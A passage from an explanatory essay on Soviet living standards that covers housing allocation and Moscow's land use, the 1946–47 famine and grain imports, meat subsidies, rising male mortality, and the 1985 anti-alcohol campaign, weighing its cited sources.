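Newcomers had a harder time. According to the Wilson Quarterly (1985), they had to find a room as someone's subtenant, then get a residence permit, before they could try to join the housing list. In more than 1,000 newer towns, industry controlled most of the housing. Employers there kept their own lists, so a worker who changed jobs could lose his place in the queue. Housing also depended on the ranking of industries, since a powerful ministry could build more flats for its workers, and flats in weapons towns were often better.

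People who already had a state flat couldn't legally sell it, but they could exchange it with another family if each wanted what the other had. When no such match could be found, a third or fourth family might join the exchange, according to Middlebury College, and some people took money to accept a worse flat. Others divided large rooms into smaller ones to make a flat look better on paper. A grown daughter who wanted to live nearer her parents might spend months finding three other households to exchange with.

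Even in the 1980s, almost a third of Leningrad's residents were on the housing list. Master and Margarita's *Housing in the Soviet Union*, a less reliable source, says waits there and in Moscow could easily be ten years or more. The length of the list partly depended on who qualified. If officials had raised the qualifying threshold from 5 to 7 square metres of living space, the list would have grown without anyone's home getting worse.

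### Cheap rent and poor repairs

People who did get a flat paid little rent. The political scientist Morton (1985) reports that rent took about 5 per cent of a family's monthly earnings, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the United States. The state had set rents in 1928 and never raised them. By the 1980s they covered a third of the cost of maintaining state housing, and people paid for the subsidy through higher prices for clothing and other goods.

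Low rent protected poor families, but it also made repairs depend on the state budget. If a flat cost 30 roubles a month to maintain and the tenant paid 10, every new flat added 20 roubles a month to the state's bills. The organisation in charge of the building lost nothing when a tenant complained about the roof, because the tenant had nowhere else to go. Low rent also gave a widow alone in three rooms little reason to move somewhere smaller, even if a family of five lived in one room across the street.

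Builders, like other Soviet suppliers, had little reason to work carefully. Morton's *Recent Reforms in the Soviet Housing Construction Process* (1979) describes construction as a seller's market.

### Why Moscow put its densest housing far out

Soviet planners also had trouble deciding where to build, because land had no price. In the World Bank study *Cities Without Land Markets*, Bertaud and Renaud (1995) compared Moscow with Paris. Both urban areas had about 9 million people and spread out in rings around a centre where jobs were concentrated.

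| | Moscow | Paris |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of built-up land used by industry, per cent | 31.5 | 5 |
| Median distance from residents to the centre, km | 10 | 7 |
| Population density 15 km out, compared with the centre | Twice as high | Much lower |

In a city with a land market, land near the centre gets more expensive as the city grows. A factory storing spare steel on a valuable site can profit by selling the land to someone who will build offices or flats. Soviet factories had no such incentive, and they needed space for large stocks of materials because deliveries were unreliable. Between 7 and 8 kilometres from the centre of Moscow, industry took up 67 per cent of the built-up land.

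With that land unavailable, the city built housing on its outer edge. The builders were *kombinats*, large organisations that made and assembled panels. Officials judged a *kombinat* on its costs and on how much floor space it completed, regardless of what the flats were worth to residents. If a *kombinat* had to build 100,000 square metres of floor space in a year and had 10 hectares of land with roads and pipes, it needed one square metre of floor space for each square metre of land. With only 5 hectares, it had to build twice as densely. Land with roads and pipes became harder to provide as the city grew, and Bertaud and Renaud think this is why blocks got taller further out.

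People who live far from the centre of a market city usually get a bigger home or a garden in return. Moscow's outer residents had the long journey without the extra space. When Muscovites began to sell flats to one another, location started to affect the price. Bertaud and Renaud report that, after allowing for differences between buildings, the location index in early 1992 was 30 per cent lower 25 kilometres out than in the centre. By the end of that year it was 42 per cent lower at only 15 kilometres.

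Those prices are good evidence that people wanted to live nearer the centre, but poor evidence of how strongly they wanted it, because the economy was collapsing and the market was new. Bertaud and Renaud also feared that high maintenance costs gave many outer blocks a negative value, though Moscow's later property boom showed that this was largely wrong there. Paris is also only one comparison, and a city with more protected land or different transport might have looked more like Moscow.

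### Too few flats, or the wrong ones?

Flats were scarce mainly because the government gave housing low priority. Morton argues that the government created the shortage itself by investing heavily in industry that drew people into the cities while deliberately spending too little on homes for them. The sudden rise in building after 1955 supports him. So does the later fall in housing's share of total investment, from nearly a quarter in the late 1950s to roughly a seventh in the late 1970s. If housing had kept the larger share and costs had stayed the same, builders could have completed over 50 percent more of it.

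That calculation is generous, since a seller's market in construction would have wasted some of the extra money. But better management alone wouldn't have ended the shortage while the leaders kept cutting housing's share.

The leaders' priorities only partly explain the location of the flats. The leaders gained nothing from making millions of workers travel further than they needed to, or from having warehouses on some of the best land in Moscow. Castañeda Dower and Pyle (2015) say in *Urban Land Misallocation and Markets in Russian Cities* that planners placed industry without knowing much about what else the land could have been used for. Priority played some part, because a city council would have struggled to evict a factory that belonged to a powerful ministry. But even a council that could evict factories would have needed some way to tell which one to move first.

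Bertaud and Renaud calculated that reducing industry's share of Moscow's land to 10 per cent, still high by international standards, would free about 100 square kilometres. Moving the factories would have been expensive, but the land already had roads and pipes, while the city was paying to build new ones at its edge.

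## 1946 to 1991: food supply, private plots and grain imports

Soviet leaders came to spend far more on food than on housing. In 1946 they took grain from villages that were about to starve. By the late 1970s they were putting about a quarter of all investment into farming and related services, but shops still ran short of meat.

### The famine of 1946–47

The war had already left grain harvests very low, and a drought in 1946 reduced that year's harvest further. Ellman (2000), in *The 1947 Soviet famine and the entitlement approach to famines*, used archival records to work out where the grain went.

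| Grain, million tons | 1945 | 1946 | Change, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvest | 47.3 | 39.6 | −16 |
| Taken by the state | 20.0 | 17.5 | −12.5 |
| Left for farms and villagers | 27.3 | 22.1 | −19 |

Villagers needed their share of the harvest for food, animal feed and the next year's seed. If the state had taken the same percentage as in 1945, it would have left them about 750,000 tons more grain. A third of a ton a year gives one person a good bread ration, so this could have fed more than 2 million people for a year.

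Ellman estimates that the famine caused 1.0 to 1.5 million excess deaths, most of them in 1947. More than half of the registered excess deaths were in Russia, but Moldova lost the largest share of its population, about 5 per cent.

The government responded by cutting grain exports by two-thirds, drawing on its reserves and lending farms more seed. It also ordered a million tons of grain and soya beans from a Chinese firm, but organised the transport so badly that less than a fifth had arrived by late March 1947. Other measures made the hunger worse. In September 1946 the government made collective farmers give back farm land they had been using for themselves, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Famine of 1946-1947*. That autumn it also took ration cards away from many people and raised food prices.

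Ellman calculates that in July 1947 the state held about 500,000 tons more grain than it needed to keep rationing going, enough to feed 1.5 million people for a year. Some of that grain may not have existed, since a later audit found that some stores held much less food than reported. Even so, Ellman seems right that the drought caused the shortage but a government with different priorities could have prevented most of the deaths. After the bad harvest of 1936, the state had used its stocks to feed people, and few died.

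The state then rebuilt its reserves from 4.7 million tons in July 1947 to 10.5 million a year later. One official purpose was to relieve future famines. In January 1948, while the reserves were growing, local officials still registered more than 2,000 deaths from starvation.

### Higher pay and new land

Until 1953 the state paid collective farms so little for compulsory deliveries that many farms lost money on them. Shoppers in the towns did better. According to *Stalin's Doctrine of Price Reductions during the Second World War*, the state lowered shop prices every spring from 1949 to 1954 and covered the cost with subsidies.

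After Stalin's death the government paid farms much more, beginning with a more than fivefold rise in the price of livestock deliveries in 1953. It also invested more in farming and taxed private plots less. *Soviet Agriculture under Brezhnev* judges that Khrushchev's early farm policies had a good effect overall. In 1950 farm incomes, including home-grown food, averaged 56 per cent of non-farm incomes. By 1976 they had reached between 82 and 88 per cent, according to estimates in Schroeder (1981), *Rural Living Standards in the Soviet Union*.

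Higher pay didn't produce enough grain for the growing cities. In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's post-Soviet market reforms, writes that in the early 1950s the leaders could either improve farming in the older regions outside the fertile "black soil" belt or plough new land in one huge campaign. He explains that they chose the campaign, which suited a system good at concentrating resources on a single project. From 1954, the Virgin Lands campaign ploughed tens of millions of hectares of steppe in Kazakhstan and Siberia, in the region the CIA called the New Lands.

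Grain output rose quickly, but much of the new land was dry and its harvests varied a lot. In 1963 drought reduced the national harvest by about a quarter. According to Gaidar, the government spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of foreign grain. Farms ran so short of feed that the number of pigs fell from 70 million to 41 million in a year.

When drought returned in 1972, Brezhnev's government protected the herds by importing more than 20 million tons of grain, most of it American. Imports soon became routine and reached a record 55.5 million tons in 1984/85, according to the blog tarih-siyaset-ekonomi (2026). At a third of a ton per person, that would have supplied 165 million people with bread for a year. But the country already had enough bread, and it needed the grain mainly because it was trying to produce more meat.

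### Why the country ran short of grain

Between 1960 and 1986 official meat consumption rose from 39.5 to 62.4 kilograms per person, and the population grew from about 212 to 279 million, so the country needed about 9 million more tons of meat in 1986 than in 1960. If animals needed 4 kilograms of grain for every kilogram of meat, the increase would have taken 36 million tons of grain a year, and at 8 kilograms it would have taken 72 million. These feeding rates are illustrative, because animals also eat hay and potatoes, but Soviet farms used a lot of feed for the meat they produced. They were short of protein feeds such as soya meal, so their animals ate more grain and gained weight slowly.

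The average grain harvest grew from about 130 million tons a year in the early 1960s to about 205 million in the late 1970s, but farms kept most of the increase, largely to feed their animals. This extra feed also helps to explain the flat state grain purchases that Gaidar treats as evidence of stagnation. Purchases stayed at about 65 million tons a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the urban population grew by 80 million.

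Much of the harvest then went to waste. Nintil, a blog that collects research on the Soviet economy, cites estimates by government experts that ending losses in production, storage and distribution would have made available 25 per cent more grain, 15 per cent more meat, and 40 per cent more fruit and vegetables. A quarter of a 180-million-ton harvest is 45 million tons, more than the country imported in most years. No government could have prevented every loss, but halving them would have replaced a large part of the imports.

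Cold and dry weather handicapped farming across much of the Soviet Union, and the grain harvest fell to about 140 million tons in 1975 but exceeded 230 million in 1978. *Reassessment of the Soviet agrarian policy in the light of today's achievements* nevertheless attributes the low yields to policy, because Russian yields have grown strongly since 2000 on the same soil. The comparison is suggestive, but later farmers had better seed and machinery and could leave the worst land unploughed. Russia also had far fewer cattle and pigs to feed after 1991, which made it easier to export grain.

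By the 1970s farming was no longer neglected, but planners often spent its large investment budget in the wrong places or funded one part of a project without the others it needed. A large new livestock complex produced little if nobody had arranged enough feed. *Reassessment of the Soviet agrarian policy* also argues that officials mistrusted farmers and supervised them so closely that neither peasants nor farm managers learned to make their own decisions. The leaders had let people starve in 1947 because they had other priorities, but by the 1970s they wanted more meat and spent heavily on it, with poor results.

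### What private plots produced

In 1966 private plots covered little more than 3 per cent of the country's sown land. They produced 64 per cent of its potatoes, 43 per cent of its vegetables, 40 per cent of its meat, 39 per cent of its milk and 66 per cent of its eggs.

Private plots appeared to be more than ten times as productive per hectare as collective farms, mostly because the figures left out the land that fed the plots' animals. A family's cow stood on the plot but grazed on collective pasture and ate hay and grain that the family had earned, bought or stolen from the collective farm. In an invented district with 100 hectares of farmland, suppose private plots cover 3 hectares and produce 30 per cent of the food by value. The plots seem about fourteen times as productive per hectare as the collective land. If their animals eat feed grown on another 20 hectares, the plots really depend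 on 23 hectares and are only about 1.4 times as productive.

Families also grew different crops on their plots. A hectare of vegetables is worth more than a hectare of wheat on any farm, but it takes much more work. Women and pensioners did much of that work, often after a day on the collective farm, and the comparison does not account for it. Still, families kept what they grew, so they had more reason to weed carefully or look after a sick calf at home than on the collective farm, where they gained almost nothing from the extra care.

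Most of the plots' produce never reached a market. A Soviet text in *Personal Subsidiary Husbandry*, on the site 17 Moments in Soviet History, reports that collective farm families in Russia used more than 70 per cent of their own milk, two-thirds of their meat and fats and about 90 per cent of their potatoes, including those they fed to animals. By about 1980, according to Schroeder, plots supplied 70 per cent of the meat these families ate and 97 per cent of their eggs. The plots therefore spared the state from feeding much of the countryside.

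Officials could still damage private farming without intending to. Schroeder describes how planners built blocks of flats in villages, and how residents who no longer had a plot beside the house lost interest in keeping animals. When the government decided to encourage private farming again, it had to find ways to persuade these residents to take it up.

### What people ate

Official yearbook figures, which Soviet History Archive's *Annual Per Capita Consumption* (2000) reproduces, show a steady move away from bread and potatoes.

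| Yearly consumption per person | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bread and other grain products, kg | 164 | 149 | 138 | 132 |
| Potatoes, kg | 143 | 130 | 109 | 107 |
| Vegetables and melons, kg | 70 | 82 | 97 | 102 |
| Fruit and berries, kg | 22 | 35 | 38 | 56 |
| Meat, kg | 39.5 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Fish, kg | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Milk and dairy products, kg | 240 | 307 | 314 | 333 |
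| Eggs | 118 | 159 | 239 | 268 |
| Sugar, kg | 28 | 38.8 | 44.4 | 44 |

Diets improved a good deal. But in the early 1970s Soviet households still consumed less than the planners' own "rational norms", according to the economist Philip Hanson, whom Nintil quotes.

The meat and milk figures make diets look better than they were. Statisticians counted lard and offal as meat, and converted butter and cheese into the milk needed to make them. Since a kilogram of butter takes roughly 20 kilograms of milk, someone who ate 6 kilograms of butter a year added about 120 kilograms to the milk figure. Output figures were an even poorer guide to diets, because people consumed only about 60 per cent of Soviet milk and farms fed most of the rest to animals.

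Nintil also cites a 1988 revelation that the authorities had been inflating the meat statistics, and that the poorest people were eating over 30 per cent less meat than in 1970. If so, their consumption fell sharply while the national average rose. Consumption also varied widely between republics. Around 1980 the average Estonian ate 80 kilograms of meat a year and the average Uzbek 31.

Collective farmers ate worse than the people they supplied. In 1968, the last year with separate figures, they ate 37 kilograms of meat per person, compared with 51 in the families of state employees. They also ate fewer vegetables, and made up the difference with bread and potatoes. Most researchers think Soviet citizens got enough calories in these decades, so complaints in the queues were mainly about quality and choice.

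### The subsidy on a kilogram of meat

After the revolt at Novocherkassk in 1962, the leaders kept paying farms more for meat but were afraid to charge shoppers more. The state budget covered the difference:

subsidy per kilogram = price paid to the farm + cost of processing and selling − shop price

By the late 1980s a farmer could sell a kilogram of meat to the state for 4 roubles and use the money to buy two kilograms in a shop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Admits Consumer Supplies Have Not Improved*. That implies a shop price of 2 roubles a kilogram. The earlier farm prices in the table and the 0.50 roubles for processing and selling are invented.

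| Price paid to the farm, roubles | Processing and selling | Shop price | Subsidy per kilogram |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.50 |

Doubling the farm price makes the subsidy five times as large. The state also loses money on every extra kilogram it sells, so producing more meat makes the budget worse.

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Leader Also Indicates That Rents May Rise* reports a Soviet economist's estimate that food subsidies cost about 41 billion roubles a year in the mid-1980s, almost half of it for meat. Siegelbaum, in *The Dying Russian Village*, calls farm subsidies the price of labour peace and says that they grew from 3.5 to 54.6 billion roubles over two decades and took 11 per cent of the state budget by 1980. The 54.6 billion and the 11 per cent don't fit together, because the 1980 budget was roughly 300 billion roubles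 and 11 per cent of that is about 33 billion. The share is probably about right for 1980, and the larger sum may belong to a later year.

The subsidy was also poorly targeted. The economist Petr Aven pointed out that only people who bought food in state shops benefited. A Muscovite who found beef at 2 roubles got the full subsidy, while someone in a town with no meat in the shops paid the market price and got no subsidy. Bread was so cheap that people fed it to their pigs. Other goods were expensive by comparison. One winter coat in Moscow cost 730 roubles, enough to buy six years' supply of meat at the state price.

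### Did oil and grain bring down the Soviet Union?

Gaidar thinks that the need for imported grain eventually destroyed the state. Foreign sellers wanted dollars or other hard currency, and few buyers who had it wanted Soviet machinery, so the country paid for its grain mainly with oil. New fields in western Siberia made this possible. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, used to telephone the head of the Siberian oil enterprise and ask for 3 million tons above the plan because "the situation with the bread is awful". High oil prices in the 1970s hid the problem for about ten years.

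In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop holding back production to support the oil price, which soon collapsed. Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. He thinks the leaders had three ways to adjust:

- They could make their Eastern European allies pay for oil in hard currency, which meant giving up control of them.
- They could cut food imports and bring back wartime levels of rationing.
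- They could make deep cuts in the arms industry, on which many cities depended.

They did none of these and instead borrowed abroad. In 1989 they approached 300 banks for a large loan, and only five were willing to take part. That left Western governments as possible lenders, and they wouldn't have lent to a country that was shooting demonstrators in Warsaw or Vilnius. On this account, Gorbachev gave up control of Eastern Europe partly because he needed their loans. In March 1991 his aide Anatoly Chernyaev feared famine in Moscow by June.

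The argument explains the leaders' weakness in foreign affairs well but is less convincing about the collapse as a whole. The figure of $20 billion looks too high, because the country probably earned less than that from all its hard-currency oil sales before the price fell. Other oil exporters lost a lot of income in 1986 and survived. The Soviet budget also had problems unrelated to oil, including an anti-alcohol campaign that reduced tax revenue. City Journal's *Collapse of an Empire*, a review of Gaidar's book, objects that he leaves almost no role for non-economic causes such as the dissidents' campaigns. Gaidar also had a personal stake in the question, because many Russians blamed reformers like him for ruining a healthy country. He wrote the book partly to prove them wrong.

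An essay from the Hoover Institution supports Harrison's view that Gorbachev's government itself dismantled the command system. The government weakened the ministries' control over supplies with a campaign against bureaucracy in 1986 and a law on enterprises in 1987, and in 1988 it abolished the party departments that supervised industry. This account fits the food shortages of 1990–91 better than one based on oil prices. The 1990 grain harvest was one of the largest in Soviet history, but farms held on to their grain because there was so little to buy with the roubles the state offered. Higher oil prices would have paid for more imports but wouldn't have given those farms a reason to sell.

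## 1965 to 1991: rising mortality and stalled life expectancy

In the 1970s Soviet families ate more meat than before and more often had a flat to themselves, but Russian men were dying younger. Life expectancy at birth is the average age babies would reach if the death rates of their birth year never changed. For Russian men it fell by almost three years between 1965 and 1980, which is very unusual for an industrial country at peace.

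### From thirty years to almost seventy

Life expectancy in the Russian Empire was about thirty years in 1897. By the late 1950s the official Soviet figure was 68.7, close to the American one, as Nicholas Eberstadt recounts in a review for The New York Review of Books. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2008) reports that infant mortality in Russia fell from over 200 deaths per 1,000 births in 1940 to 26.6 in 1965.

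Much of this gain came from controlling infections, which the health service had managed even in cities without sewers. Brainerd thinks better food, cleaner water and women's schooling probably helped too.

The table compares approximate official figures for Russia with those for the United States and Hungary, a member of the Soviet bloc.

| Life expectancy at birth, years | 1965 | 1980 | 1987 | 1991 |
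|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men, Russia | 64.3 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Men, Hungary | 66.7 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Men, United States | 66.8 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Women, Russia | 73.4 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Women, Hungary | 71.5 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Women, United States | 73.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 |

Russian men's life expectancy was 2.5 years lower than American men's in 1965 and 8.5 years lower in 1980. A little over half of the increase in the gap came from American men living longer, and the rest from Russian men dying younger. Russian women fell behind American women almost entirely because their own life expectancy did not rise. The decline among men was largest in Russia, but Brainerd found a similar pattern in the other Soviet republics.

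### Were more babies dying?

Western researchers first noticed the problem in infant mortality figures. The official rate rose by about a third in the early 1970s, and then the government stopped publishing it. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* adds that after 1975 Soviet statistics no longer included death rates for any age group.

In *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's*, Davis and Feshbach (1980) investigated the rise using information the Soviet authorities had released. They described influenza that killed tens of thousands of babies a year, contaminated infant formula, and the harm repeated abortions did to women's health. From scattered local reports, Feshbach estimated that infant mortality might have reached 40 per 1,000, about three times the Western European rate.

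A rising infant mortality rate can also mean that officials are counting deaths more completely. If 50 of every 1,000 babies in a remote district die, and the authorities go from registering 30 of those deaths to registering 40, the official rate rises by a third although no more babies are dying. Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986) that better registration of this kind could explain the Soviet increase, and that the evidence for a real increase was weak.

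The Soviet definition made the figures harder still to interpret. Statisticians left out very premature or very small babies who died within seven days of birth, whom the World Health Organization recommends counting. If doctors kept such a baby alive until the eighth day and it then died, the death raised the reported rate. Anderson and Silver calculated that Soviet rates needed to be raised by 22 to 25 per cent to match the international definition. Later official figures put infant mortality in 1980 at about 27 per 1,000, or 34 after the larger adjustment, so Feshbach's estimate was probably too high.

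Brainerd used regional figures from the archives to test whether better registration explained the rise in infant mortality. If it explained all of the rise, mortality should not have risen in places that had registered almost every birth and death for decades. Yet it rose by 14 per cent in Moscow between 1971 and 1975, and by almost 60 per cent in the Khabarovsk region in the Far East. It fell in some other regions, with no obvious geographical pattern. Some of the rise was probably real, although better counting in Central Asia and the Caucasus may well have exaggerated the national figure.

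### Who was dying, and of what

Even if all of the rise in infant mortality was real, it amounted to about 8 more deaths per 1,000 births. Each of those deaths meant the loss of almost seventy years of life, so together they would have lowered life expectancy by about half a year. Life expectancy among Russian men fell by much more, mainly because adult mortality rose.

Between 1960 and 1975 Soviet death rates rose by almost 20 per cent for people in their fifties and by more than 30 per cent for those in their forties, according to Eberstadt. A reader pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books that in the 1970s death rates fell by 5 per cent for children aged one to four and didn't change for people aged five to forty. The rise in mortality was concentrated among babies and the middle-aged, especially men.

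Heart disease and injuries accounted for much of the rise in male mortality. Davis and Feshbach estimated that accidents caused up to a fifth of the rise in deaths among men in their late thirties. The Soviet Union had about a tenth as many motor vehicles as the United States but just as many road deaths.

Alcohol contributed to both causes. *Alcohol in the Family* (Brainerd and Malkova, 2024) reports that recorded sales in Russia rose from 4.6 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1960 to 10.5 in 1980. People also drank *samogon* (home-made spirits), and much of the drinking was in binges. In the late 1970s alcohol poisoning killed 40.5 per 100,000 Russian men and 9.4 per 100,000 Russian women a year, compared with 0.2 per 100,000 people in the United States.

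Alexander Nemtsov, in *Alcohol-related human losses in Russia in the 1980s and 1990s* (2002), attributes 32 per cent of all Russian deaths in the early 1980s directly or indirectly to alcohol. Death certificates could easily omit alcohol's role. Autopsies from 1990 to 2004 in Barnaul, a Siberian city, found lethal or near-lethal levels of alcohol in 21 per cent of the men whose deaths doctors had attributed to circulatory disease.

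### The campaign of 1985

In May 1985, two months after Gorbachev came to power, his government announced a campaign against drinking. It cut vodka production, banned shops from selling vodka before 2 p.m. on working days and raised the drinking age from 18 to 21. It also raised prices by about a quarter in both 1985 and 1986.

Recorded alcohol sales in Russia halved between 1984 and 1986. Total drinking fell less, from 14.6 litres per person to 10.8, because people made more *samogon* (home-distilled spirits). Some turned to worse substitutes. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, mention that sales of alcohol-based glue rose from 760 to 1,000 tons.

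Deaths fell at once, but a national fall could have had other causes. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore compared Russia's regions. If the campaign was responsible, deaths should have fallen most where people had been drinking most. In simplified form, their model for each region and year is

death rate = usual level in the region + national level that year + β × litres per person before the campaign

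β can differ from year to year. In 1988 it was −0.24, so for every extra litre a region drank before the campaign, its death rate fell by a further 0.24 per 1,000 people. The median region had drunk 14.38 litres, so the campaign lowered its death rate by an estimated 3.5 per 1,000. Across Russia's 141.5 million people, that comes to about 490,000 fewer deaths in 1988. Adding the estimates for 1985, 1986 and 1989 brings the total to 1.6 million, or 24 per cent fewer deaths than before the campaign.

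This estimate is probably too high. Comparing a region that drank 16 litres with one that drank 12 shows the effect of a 4-litre difference, but the calculation extrapolates from that to a region that drank nothing. The estimate also fits poorly with the number of people who died. Nemtsov gives a fall in the death rate from 11.6 per 1,000 to 10.5 by 1986, while Bhattacharya and colleagues credit the campaign with a reduction of 2.8 in that year. If both are right, the rate would have risen by about 15 per cent in two years without the campaign, after decades of slow increase. Medical Xpress (2011) reported an earlier estimate of 12 per cent and 665,000 deaths, so the result seems sensitive to method.

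Nemtsov estimated that the anti-alcohol campaign saved 1.22 million lives between 1986 and 1991, or 11.4 per cent of the deaths he expected without it. Brainerd and Malkova found that mortality in 1986 fell by at least 8 per cent more in the regions with the most alcohol-related deaths than in those with the fewest. They say "at least" because the campaign also saved lives in the comparison regions. The best guess seems to be that the campaign reduced deaths by about a tenth, or some 200,000 a year.

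Deaths fell by similar proportions among men and women, and fell most between the ages of 25 and 54. Infant mortality also fell, by at least 8 per cent in the regions with the most alcohol-related deaths. Brainerd and Malkova trace this decline to fewer deaths among babies more than a week old, mainly from respiratory disease and accidents such as choking. This suggests that sober parents looked after their babies better.

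Comparisons with other places also suggest that the anti-alcohol campaign reduced deaths. Bhattacharya and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths in the Baltic republics and Ukraine, and a weaker one in Central Asia, where many people were Muslim and drank less. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had no such campaign, did not see a similar fall.

The campaign is strong evidence that less drinking saved lives, but only indirect evidence about why death rates had risen since 1965. If cutting consumption by 3.8 litres reduced deaths by about 10 per cent, the 5.9-litre rise in Russians' purchases between 1960 and 1980 would have increased them by roughly 15 per cent. Counting purchases that only replaced *samogon* inflates this estimate, and leaving out the slow damage from years of heavy drinking lowers it. Alcohol probably explains a large part, but not all, of the increase in death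 rates among middle-aged men.

### Vodka and the budget

Alcohol taxes brought in about an eighth of the state's revenue in the early 1980s. In 1979 families spent 15 to 20 per cent of their disposable income on drink. Vodka also suited planners who had paid out more roubles than there were goods to buy, because it took very little steel to make and sold for many times its cost.

But drinking also reduced output. Observers cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that the resulting absences, accidents and bad work cost the economy about 10 per cent of national income. The tax moved roubles from drinkers to the state, whereas drunkenness at work left the country with fewer tanks and refrigerators. Even a ruler who cared only about output had good reason to want less drinking, if he could replace the revenue. The obvious way to replace it was to charge more for food, which Soviet leaders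 had been afraid to do since the revolt at Novocherkassk.

The government officially ended the anti-alcohol campaign in October 1988, because people hated it and the government needed the revenue from alcohol sales. Alcohol consumption took about three years to recover. Bhattacharya and colleagues think this recovery explains much of the surge in Russian deaths after 1991, partly because some of the people the campaign had saved were in poor health and died a few years later.

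### Hospitals, cigarettes and dirty air

Eberstadt blames the leaders' priorities for much of the health crisis. He cites estimates that health care's share of GNP fell from 9.8 per cent in 1955 to 7.5 per cent in 1977. In his view, the leaders wanted to protect investment and the armed forces as growth slowed. They knew people would notice missing meat or refrigerators, and expected fewer complaints about something as intangible as medical care. Senior officials, who had their own clinics, wouldn't have noticed the difference.

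He infers this motive from the budget, but health spending could rise even as its share fell. If the economy grew by 4 per cent a year from 1955 to 1977, health spending rose by about 80 per cent. But medicine was becoming more expensive everywhere, and Western countries were spending a growing share of their output on it.

Planners also spent the money on the wrong things, adding beds and doctors, which were easy to count. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many health workers as the United States, but its hospitals often lacked drugs, anaesthetics and disposable needles. One Moscow heart clinic was on the top floor of a five-storey building without a lift. The Wilson Quarterly reports that influenza, pneumonia and similar illnesses became five times as common between 1960 and 1979. Feshbach suspected that vaccines were of poor quality or spoiled in transit, and the magazine raises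 the possibility that manufacturers diluted them to meet their output quotas. Nobody has proved that they did, but Soviet plan targets encouraged that kind of cheating.

Poor hospitals can't easily explain why more people died than before, unless care was getting worse. They better explain why Russians didn't share the West's progress. From the late 1960s, American deaths from heart disease fell as doctors treated more people for high blood pressure and fewer people smoked.

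Smoking helps explain why men did so much worse than women, because Soviet men smoked heavily and few women did. But its effects build up over decades, so it can't account for the sudden improvement in 1985. Soviet diets were becoming fattier, but so were diets in countries where people lived much longer. Davis and Feshbach linked pollution to respiratory disease, and an underground Soviet book claimed that birth defects were rising by 5 or 6 per cent a year, a figure no one has confirmed. Pollution should also have harmed small children, yet death rates between the ages of one and four fell.

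### Why children grew taller while their fathers died

Height is a useful check on Soviet statistics because it reflects how well children ate and how often they were ill. Brainerd collected decades of measurements from Soviet schools and compared them with American growth charts. A child at the 10th percentile on these charts is taller than only 10 per cent of American children of the same age.

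Boys born in Moscow before the mid-1920s were only at about the 1st to 5th percentile for height. Soviet children born around 1945 were at roughly the 10th percentile, and those born in the late 1960s were at about the 40th. The adult height of men in Russia rose by 1.8 centimetres per decade of birth between 1945 and 1970, about as fast as in Greece. Short people gained almost as much as tall ones, so the improvement wasn't confined to a privileged few. The school surveys sometimes left out sickly children, which makes the averages too high, but a separate survey of adults shows the same trend.

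The height of 13-year-old boys in Moscow rose from the 15th percentile for those born in 1945 to the 36th for those born in 1956, then fell to the 27th for those born in 1978. In an early draft, Brainerd (2003) concluded that living standards had worsened significantly in the later Soviet decades. The 2008 version is less gloomy and describes the record before 1970 as impressive.

Children could grow taller while more adults died because the two measures describe different people at different times. A man who died at 45 in 1975 was born in 1930. He lived through the famine of 1932–33 and the war as a child, and may have been drinking heavily for twenty years. His son, born in 1960, had vaccinations and plenty of milk. Higher wages could also have helped the son by paying for his milk and harmed the father by paying for his vodka.

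### How much was due to priorities?

The Soviet military burden does not appear to have been the main cause of these deaths. Between 1965 and 1980, Russian men fell 6 years further behind Americans in life expectancy, and Hungarian men fell 4.4 years further behind, although Hungary spent a far smaller share of its output on arms. Arms spending could therefore explain at most 1.6 of those 6 years, and heavier drinking in Russia probably accounts for some of that.

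Hungary is an extreme comparison because it had one of the worst records in Eastern Europe. Men's life expectancy hardly changed in Czechoslovakia and rose slightly in East Germany. Like the Soviet Union, all three countries had central planning and had favoured heavy industry. The comparison suggests that planning alone didn't make a decline as large as Russia's unavoidable, though the shared system may still have contributed to it.

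It is fair to blame the rulers' priorities in part for the shortage of drugs and equipment and the state's dependence on vodka taxes, and entirely for the halt in published statistics, which made it harder for Soviet doctors to argue for a change of policy. But some failures would have cost very little to fix. Many of the babies who died of influenza had rickets, which cheap vitamin D could have prevented without cuts to military production.

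The anti-alcohol campaign didn't take resources from the army either, apart from the lost tax revenue. The leaders overrode consumers' choices partly to get more work out of them, and the campaign added about three years to the life expectancy of Russian men. Bhattacharya and colleagues caution that saving lives doesn't prove the campaign made people better off, because it also deprived them of alcohol they wanted. Many plainly did want it, judging by their use of glue as a substitute.

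## 1950s to 1991: Soviet consumption compared with the West and Eastern Europe

Consumption is harder to compare between countries than life expectancy, which is measured in years everywhere. Soviet officials set the exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, so converting a Soviet wage to dollars at the official rate shows very little about what it could buy.

### Two baskets and two sets of prices

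Economists get round this by matching similar goods in the two countries and finding the price of each in both currencies. They then value both countries' baskets at Soviet prices, and again at American prices. In an invented example, people buy only bread, which costs 1 rouble or 2 dollars, and appliances, which cost 10 roubles or 3 dollars each.

| | Soviet basket | American basket | Soviet as per cent of American |
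|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bread | 10 | 12 | 83 |
| Appliances | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Value in roubles | 20 | 72 | 28 |
| Value in dollars | 23 | 42 | 55 |

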